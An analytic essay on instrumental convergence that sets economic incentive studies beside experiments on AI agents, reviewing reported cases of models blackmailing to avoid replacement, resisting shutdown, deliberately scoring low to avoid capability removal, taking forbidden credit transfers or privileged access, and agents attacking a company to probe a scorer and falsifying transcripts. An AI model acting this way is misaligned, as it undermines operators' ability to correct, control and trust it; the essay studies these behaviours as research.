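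The new plan guaranteed workers about their old wage and paid the piece rate only to those who would earn more by it. Suppose the old wage was $100 a day for installing at least three windshields, and the new plan pays $25 per windshield if that comes to more than $100. A worker who installs three still gets $100, and one who installs five gets $125. Workers who think an extra $25 is worth installing two more windshields will install five, and the rest can carry on as before. The model therefore predicts that output won't fall, and that it will rise if the piece rate is high enough to persuade some workers to install more. It also predicts that output will vary more between workers, and that the firm will attract and keep more able workers, since they gain most from the new plan.

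The prediction depends on the guarantee. Lazear points out that switching to piece rates doesn't always raise output, because a firm that pays by the hour can demand a high minimum output. If it dropped that minimum along with the hourly wage, workers might choose to produce less.

All of Lazear's predictions came true. Output per worker rose by 20% to 36%, depending on which other factors he held constant. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from keeping and hiring more productive people. Absenteeism fell, and workers received about half of their increase in productivity as higher pay. The published version of *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) puts the increase in output per worker at 44% and reports that profits rose too, so Safelite had apparently stayed in business with a pay system that didn't maximize profit, as Alchian said firms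 could.

Other changes under the new managers might have contributed to these gains. A later experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia reduced this worry by assigning nine planters at random to piece rates or fixed wages. Piece rates raised their productivity by about 20%, a smaller gain than at Safelite.

The Safelite prediction depends on assumptions about the workers' goals. In Tarsney's terms, the new plan offers more by inclusion, because workers can still choose the old combination of work and pay. If we knew nothing about their goals, we could infer that they would be willing to accept the plan, but not that they would install more windshields. Lazear could predict the extra work because he assumed that they wanted money and disliked effort. He knew this about windshield installers before seeing any data, and we have no comparable knowledge of an unfamiliar AI.

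Lazear wrote in 1996 that his data "unambiguously refuted" claims that money can reduce effort. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe a financial penalty that had the opposite of its intended effect. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents arrived late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

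Lateness rose over the next few weeks in the six centers with a fine and settled at about twice its earlier level. It didn't rise in the other four. The six centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under it.

One of the two explanations Gneezy and Rustichini suggest is that parents had felt that arriving late imposed on the teacher's generosity, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. If so, a forecaster would have had to know about the parents' sense of obligation as well as their dislike of paying.

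The other explanation relies on the parents' beliefs rather than on any such feelings. Nobody had told them what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared something worse than a small fine. Suppose a mother thought there was a 10% chance that the center would expel her child, and that this would be as bad for her as losing $100. Her expected cost of being late was then $10. If the fine convinces her that $3 is the whole penalty, that cost falls to $3. On this account, the parents responded rationally to their incentives, and the forecast failed because it left out what they had believed before the fine.

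This second explanation could apply to an AI with any goals. Suppose an operator announces that a machine caught taking extra computing power will lose a day of running time. If the machine had expected the operator to shut it down for good, the announcement makes taking the power more attractive, because the penalty is milder than it expected. To predict the effect of a penalty, a forecaster needs to know what the agent would otherwise have expected.

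Gneezy and Rustichini tested rewards in a companion experiment, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), in which students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students paid only a flat fee got about 28 right on average. Those also paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got only 23, but those paid one or three shekels got about 34 or 35, so incentives worked in the expected direction once they were large enough. In a 2011 review of later research, *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, Gneezy, Stephan Meier and Pedro Rey-Biel concluded that the effect of an incentive depends on its design and on how it interacts with people's other motives. An economist can therefore improve on the simple prediction only by learning more about the people involved.

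### Messy human motives

Human beings are the most intelligent agents we can observe, so they are an obvious test of claims about what intelligence leads to. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro cites people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for his drives, and objects that people without this desire should count as evidence against them. The Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made a person more fit to act for Satan. Other people give up some of their mental abilities for the sake of other pleasures, or turn down high-powered careers. To defend Omohundro's claim, one must assume either that a typical superintelligent AI would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that people like these would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. (It might also be that he defined self-improvement too narrowly.)

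*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) includes "the messy case of human motivations" among four challenges to the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Häggström considers all four far from conclusive, but thinks they call for caution about predictions. In an extract from the paper on his blog, he says these predictions are about what might plausibly happen under various circumstances, not what will happen. He still uses the framework because he knows of no other for predicting what a superintelligence would want.

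In his 2021 paper, Häggström explains how human motives differ from those of an agent with one fixed goal. People search for the meaning of life, which suggests they don't clearly know their final goals, if they have any. Some try one aim after another until one suits them. This makes them relatively easy for other people and their culture to influence. He attributes this flexibility to confusion, not greater intelligence. A paperclip maximizer would know exactly what it wanted and refuse to be distracted. The closest human comparison he offers is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

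*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by contrast, argues that having many values keeps an intelligent agent flexible and balanced in a world it can't fully predict, so a superintelligence wouldn't treat them as an imperfection to remove. On this view, intelligent AIs will have to be as opportunistic as people.

Having many values doesn't necessarily make someone hard to predict. Someone who cares about music, her children and her garden can still have a single utility function, as long as she trades them off in a stable way. She is harder to predict when the trade-offs change with her mood, her company or the way someone describes her options. At Safelite, workers surely had many motives, but the new plan paid them all for the same thing, and average output rose. In Haifa, a small fine may have changed which of the parents' motives mattered. Neither side has shown that greater intelligence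 makes such shifts rarer, though an agent that can foresee its own shifts would have some reason to prevent those that interfere with its plans.

Häggström's way of describing fixed goals also creates a problem for forecasters. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that instead". This is a consistent way to use the word "goal", but it means we can identify the AI's true goal only after seeing what it does. Before the switch, the two kinds of AI might behave identically, so a forecaster couldn't have known which one to expect.

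### Firms, people and an unknown AI

The table compares what a forecaster can use in each case. The last column describes an AI whose goals we don't know and which may become much more capable than current systems.

| | Firms | People | An unknown AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of goals | Owners usually want profit, though managers may want other things | Common human motives, and each person's words and past conduct | Its training and instructions, which may not determine its goals |
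| Selection pressure | Losses repeatedly remove firms | Evolution shaped shared motives, but markets rarely punish a single foolish choice | Training and customers select for useful behavior, not for what it does with its first chance of power |
| External constraints | Competitors, customers and the law | Income, time, the law and other people | Operators and security at first; perhaps only physics and rivals later |
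| Past cases to learn from | Very many firms over centuries | Billions of people | Many weaker systems, but no superintelligence |
| Feedback on errors | Frequent, from sales and profits | Frequent, from everyday life and experiments | Frequent for weaker systems; possibly too late for a superintelligence |

The AI case is weaker in every row of the table, and the weaknesses add to one another. When economists don't know a manager's goals, they can rely on competition to remove firms that ignore profit. When competition is weak, they can look at how similar managers behaved in the past. Someone predicting a superintelligence's first bid for power can do neither. The prediction therefore rests almost entirely on the convergence argument, whereas in economics the corresponding argument is usually one source of evidence among several.

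An AI may still be easier to predict than a person in one respect that the table leaves out, because it might pursue its goals more consistently. People forget their plans, give in to temptation and fail to do easy things that would clearly benefit them.

We can calculate how much this would help when an agent has two options, A and B. Let s be the probability that A serves the agent's goals better, and let c be the probability that the agent chooses whichever option serves them better. The probability that it chooses A is then

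c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s).

Suppose A is better for 90% of the goals the agent might have. If the agent chooses the better option for its goal 70% of the time, as a distracted person might, it will choose A with a probability of 0.66. If it does so 99% of the time, the probability is 0.892. But if A is better for only half of the possible goals, the probability is 0.5 however consistent the agent is. Greater consistency therefore strengthens a forecast only when most of the possible goals favor the same option. It would do much more to strengthen the forecast that a machine won't choose Stop than the forecast that it will choose Expand over Continue.

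Consistency could also make mistakes more serious. Lazear didn't have to know why any particular worker wanted money, because a few unusual workers couldn't change the result for the whole company. But a single powerful AI with an unusual goal could determine the whole outcome, and if it were very consistent, it wouldn't drop that goal out of boredom or doubt.

Another advantage of software for the forecaster is that researchers can start many copies of a program from exactly the same state and change one feature of the situation at a time. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't restart the year with the same parents and a larger fine. Repeated trials of a program could show how it responds to incentives even if nobody knows its ultimate goals, provided it doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a trial.

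They can't replace feedback from the situation that matters most. If piece rates had lowered output at Safelite, the managers could have gone back to hourly wages and learned from the mistake. The day-care centers withdrew their fine, but parents kept coming late. Similarly, if an operator misjudged how an AI would respond to a threat of shutdown, withdrawing the threat might not restore its earlier behavior. An AI that had already gained control of its hardware could ignore the correction altogether.

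## Checking the forecast against existing AI systems

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers can give today's language models an opportunity to resist shutdown or take resources, and count how often they do so. Since 2025, several groups have done this with models working as agents, which run commands and send messages to carry out a task. In some experiments a model resisted in nearly every run, and in others it never did. Adding a few sentences of instruction sometimes reduced resistance from nearly every run to none, so the rates mean little without the details of the test.

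### What a fair test needs

The instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, so a fair test gives the same agent different goals in the same situation. An experimenter might ask one copy of a model to translate letters, another to design a molecule and a third to schedule trains, and give each access to a spare server that the operator has told it not to use. If all three use the server when it would help them, the result supports the thesis. If only the train scheduler does, the cause is probably specific to that task.

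The test also needs a control in which the server is useless. A model that takes it anyway isn't taking it as a means to its goal. The evidence for an instrumental motive is therefore how much more often models take the server when it would help than when it wouldn't.

Finally, the experimenter has to exclude other explanations of the same behavior:

- Ambiguous instructions: the model believes its user wants it to act this way.
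- Imitation: the model has read many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and it acts out another one.
- Direct reward: training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, so it has learned to get past any obstacle without working out what staying in operation is good for.

An experimenter can check for ambiguity by rewording the instructions, for imitation by changing the text the model learns from, and for direct reward by replacing the shutdown with an ordinary obstacle, such as a locked file.

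Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe a case in which apparent self-preservation came almost entirely from ambiguous instructions. They gave the language model DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test, along with a document stating that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of their abilities removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. The instructions included a sentence saying that the developers wanted to find out whether R1 could be deployed, and R1's written reasoning showed that it took this to mean the developers wanted a low score. The researchers removed that sentence and moved the consequences into a record of past changes, which made clear that they still applied. The rate of low scores fell to about 4%. The same changes reduced the rate in OpenAI's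 o3 from about 32% to zero.

### Why one striking case is weak evidence

A single transcript of a model resisting shutdown may fit several explanations almost equally well. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can result from confusion. Suppose a model with an instrumental motive would resist shutdown in a certain scenario 90% of the time, and a confused model would resist 80% of the time. If we thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, seeing the model resist once should raise our probability for the instrumental motive only from 50% to 53%.

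We also need to know how many scenarios the experimenters tried. If a model does something alarming in 1% of scenarios for reasons unrelated to its goals, someone who tries 200 scenarios has an 87% chance of finding at least one case to publish. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report in *Propensity Inference* that the first versions of their tests typically produced no cases, so they had to change the tests to get any behavior to study. They believe this is common in the field.

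Searching in this way can also spoil a later comparison. Suppose experimenters threaten a model with replacement and keep rewording the scenario until it misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and it misbehaves less. This drop is weak evidence that the model was protecting itself, because they chose wording that produced misbehavior alongside the threat, and almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They reduced it by judging each revision on its average effect over randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models.

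### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

The best-known case comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how a model had access to a fictional company's emails while the experimenters studied its reaction when its goal conflicted with the company's or when it faced replacement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts one version, in which Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. In a scenario that Anthropic called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room with failing oxygen, and the model often let him die by not reporting the emergency.

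The thesis predicts blackmail under a goal conflict. An agent whose successor will pursue a different goal has a reason to prevent the replacement, which Bostrom listed as goal-content integrity. But the experimenters also removed the conflict by giving the model no explicit goal and stating that its replacement would have the same goals and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a result quoted in a reader's comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

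This second result counts against the instrumental explanation. An agent that cares only about achieving its goal should welcome a more capable successor with the same goal. Some models did have an instrumental reason for their behavior, because they doubted the company's claim that the replacement shared their goal. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented an ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. A desire to survive for its own sake or an imitation of fiction would explain the behavior at least as well as convergence does.

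The frequency of blackmail in these scenarios is also weak evidence of how often models would do it elsewhere. The emails contained both a threat and a means of countering it, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers list adjustments they made to bring the behavior out.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, adapted some of these scenarios for a more systematic study. They collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 test environments. In one environment, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the situation. They called six of these strategic because they affect whether misbehavior would serve the model's goals. Examples are a conflict of goals, a threat of replacement, and whether the act would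 succeed. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports that giving the model a goal and introducing a conflict with humans each multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behavior, though this share depends on which features the researchers chose to include.

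The thesis predicted the direction of both effects. But four other features had larger effects than the threat of replacement, including instructions to avoid acts that humans would disapprove of and instructions about acting independently. A conflict might also increase misbehavior just by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity. And the study can't show that different goals lead to the same means, because the researchers varied whether the model had a stated goal but not which goal it had.

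### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. As Thorstad reports, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

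Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Without advance warning, it did so in 7% of runs. The other 93% included harmless reactions, such as trying to submit its answers early, so that figure is not a rate of sabotage. When they told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions and told the model to keep requesting problems, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there even when they said the model would be wiped and replaced. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs.

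They concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions to follow. Its written reasoning supports this. In 89% of the runs in which it had been told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the comments, one of the researchers compared the model's position to that of someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early and suspects that the real challenge is to get around this.

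A participant in a one-week research program run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, later repeated the test on o4-mini. *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts, compared with 23% in the original study, and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's clarified instructions. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Palisade's own attempts at clarification worked less well than DeepMind's, which suggests the models were sensitive to the exact wording.

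In DeepMind's most informative condition for the thesis, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Submitting the answers removed any need to survive in order to finish the math problems, but it would not have weakened a desire to survive for its own sake. The experiments therefore count against a survival instinct and fit an instrumental motive, but they fit a trained habit of finishing tasks just as well. They also don't test whether agents with different goals converge on the same behavior, because every model had the same goal.

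Thorstad also draws only a limited conclusion about catastrophe, because the task involved no significant harm, it was the only task in the study, and clear instructions removed most of the resistance. He adds that most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4. That is true of the runs in which models were told to allow shutdown, but without that instruction three of the thirteen models resisted nearly every time.

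### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer to a fair test by controlling for usefulness. They gave ten models seven computer tasks that an office assistant might do. In one, a cloud service is running out of credits. The model can cut the service's consumption and ask for a larger budget, or take credits from another team without the required approval. The other tasks offer shortcuts such as using a more privileged account or interfering with the controls that will shut down a machine.

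The researchers ran each task in eight conditions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. The models used the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and the rate varied widely between conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which models used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful, with the official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
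| Useful, with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden and useful, with the official route blocked | 37 |

The difference between 17 cases and 1 is good evidence for an instrumental motive, since the models had permission in both conditions and only the usefulness of the shortcut differed. It also counts against imitation and confusion as complete explanations, because neither should depend so much on whether the shortcut works. The rise from 4 cases to 37 when the official route was blocked fits the earlier claim that an agent becomes more willing to take a risk when its best alternative gets worse.

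But these results also show that a forecast based on convergence alone could be far off. The earlier forecaster gave a probability of 0.5 to a machine's seeking resources against its operator's wishes. In the first condition of the table, models broke the rules in 2% of runs. A forecast of 0.5 would have had a Brier score of 0.25 there, compared with about 0.02 for a forecast of 2%. The forecaster could fairly reply that the goals of these models weren't unknown, because developers had trained them to follow instructions. In that case, their training was a much better guide to their behavior than the thesis was.

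Use of the shortcut also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it in 168 runs each. When the official route to more cloud credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would resolve the matter later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

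Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. If convergence were broad, we would expect a more even spread, but the tasks differed in both their goals and their shortcuts, so we can't tell which caused the unevenness. To find out, someone would have to offer the same shortcut to models with different goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behavior doesn't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

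### Following one model through training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving results, so it might strengthen instrumental behavior. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover subjects such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another model judges whether each answer shows the behavior being tested.

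Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the benchmark to 16 successive versions of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model showed instrumental behavior in 25% of its answers after training to imitate example answers, and in 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as math and coding, the rate reached 46% and then fell to 12%.

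Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing the behavior and 3 started. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the behavior also fell from 36% to 22% after reinforcement learning.

The early rise matches the prediction of a simple version of the thesis and the later fall goes against it, but neither is strong evidence. A reward for correct math gives a model little reason to pursue money or survival, and the model may have become less inclined to write about such things without any change in its goals. The prompts also contain strong hints. One includes a warning that climate skeptics may disrupt a conference the model is organizing, and a question about steps that humans may not immediately notice. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69%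 of answers on average, and on 55% when the rate was at its peak. The study did not test Turner's worry about very long training to achieve outcomes in the world.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

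The thesis predicts that agents will seek information that helps them reach their goals, and agents with different hacking tasks did seek the same information. But the agents all had much the same final aim, a passing score, which training may have rewarded directly. They also shared ideas and came from a few models, so their 700 decisions amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations. The incident therefore resembles the blocked-route condition in the office tasks more than convergence from many different goals.

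Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent that wanted only its own passing score had little reason to do this. METR's conclusions about motives are somewhat uncertain, because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI tools, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

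### Learning the thesis from text

Language models are trained on text that includes science fiction about rebellious machines and essays on instrumental convergence. They might behave as the thesis predicts because this text describes AI systems behaving that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on different texts. They asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI would do, each offering a choice between a good action and a bad one that would be useful for many goals. On the questions drawn from articles and similar sources, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the text, raised it to 51%, while adding documents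 about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%.

These figures show that what a model reads about AI affects what it says an AI would do. They don't show that ordinary text makes models seek power, because a model that picked between the two actions at random would choose the bad one 50% of the time. The stories about bad AI had no such effect on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After further training to be helpful and safe, the model that had read those stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a more lasting effect. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had read them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

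If stories cause the behavior, a forecast based on convergence might come true for the wrong reason, and developers could prevent the behavior by changing the stories. But a model could also learn from the same texts that computing power is useful and apply the idea correctly. Someone who learns in school that savings help in an emergency still saves for an instrumental reason. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the situation so that the familiar action no longer helps. A model that is only acting out a story should carry on, while one acting for the instrumental reason should stop. The models in the office tasks mostly stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, models still resisted a replacement that would have served the same goals better, which looks more like acting out a story.

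### Whether tests like these can refute the thesis

If a model resists shutdown, a defender of the thesis can say that it recognized the value of staying in operation. If the model complies, the defender can say that it recognized this too but cared more about following instructions. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argues almost exactly this way, and doesn't see what alternative hypothesis anyone could have. If the thesis fits both results equally well, neither is evidence for it.

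One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing two claims. The narrow claim is that a model will try to prevent a shutdown that would interrupt its current task. The general claim is that reinforcement learning gives a model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow claim was enough to explain Palisade's results. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a model that worked out in every conversation that survival was useful would be about as dangerous as one that always wanted to survive.

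The researcher and the commenter disagree because they have different expectations about control. The researcher expects that if a model gets its goals from its instructions, operators can add a rule that overrides everything else. The commenter thinks that operators would have to rule out each harmful means separately, and that they can't anticipate them all. Operators could gather evidence on this by giving models a general rule against anything their creators would disapprove of, then offering them several convergent means that the rule doesn't mention. Another commenter suggested giving a model its goal through training instead of instructions. One of the researchers expected this to strengthen the model's resistance to shutdown.

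Whether resources would help with a wide range of goals depends on the goals and the world, not on what any agent does, so no experiment on behavior can refute the claim that they would. But an experiment can refute a forecast that agents of a certain kind will seek resources in a certain situation, if the forecaster names the agents, the situation and the expected rate beforehand. The office tasks could have counted against such a forecast, because an instrumental explanation would have been very hard to defend if models had used the useless shortcut as often as the useful one.

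Omohundro says the drives appear unless something counteracts them. Developers train nearly all commercial models to obey, which could counteract the drives, so obedience in a test is weak evidence against them. But a forecaster who defends the prediction this way should say how strong an opportunity to act on the drives would have to be to overcome the training.

### How far the results carry over to superintelligence

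The evidence is mixed on whether convergent behavior grows steadily with ability. If it did, we could extend the trend to more capable systems. The three models that resisted in Palisade's tests were the most capable ones tested, and the larger OLMo model showed more instrumental behavior than the smaller one at both stages of training. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in the office tasks. Across 23 models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic features became neither more nor less important as capabilities improved. They found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals, though this varied a lot between models.

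A test with small stakes also can't show what an agent would do with a chance of near-absolute power, which is where Tarsney's argument is strongest. A model that leaves 500 credits alone gives up very little, and it might choose differently if success would permanently free it from its operator. Experimenters can only simulate such a chance, and a capable model might notice the simulation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of their 1,680 runs that a model suspected a test, but they couldn't detect suspicions that the models didn't express.

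Tests can also miss rare behavior. A model that broke the rules once in every 1,000 runs would have an 85% chance of getting through 168 runs without a violation. Over a million runs, it would break them about 1,000 times. A clean record in a test of this size is therefore much better evidence about the next run than about a system that will have many opportunities to break the rules and needs to succeed only once.

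The effect of usefulness may carry over better than the rates do. Bostrom expects convergent reasons to predict behavior better as agents become more intelligent. If he is right, the gap between the useful and useless conditions should widen when researchers repeat the test on more capable models, at least when obedience training stays the same. A gap that stayed constant or shrank over several generations of models would be evidence against his prediction well before anyone built a superintelligence.
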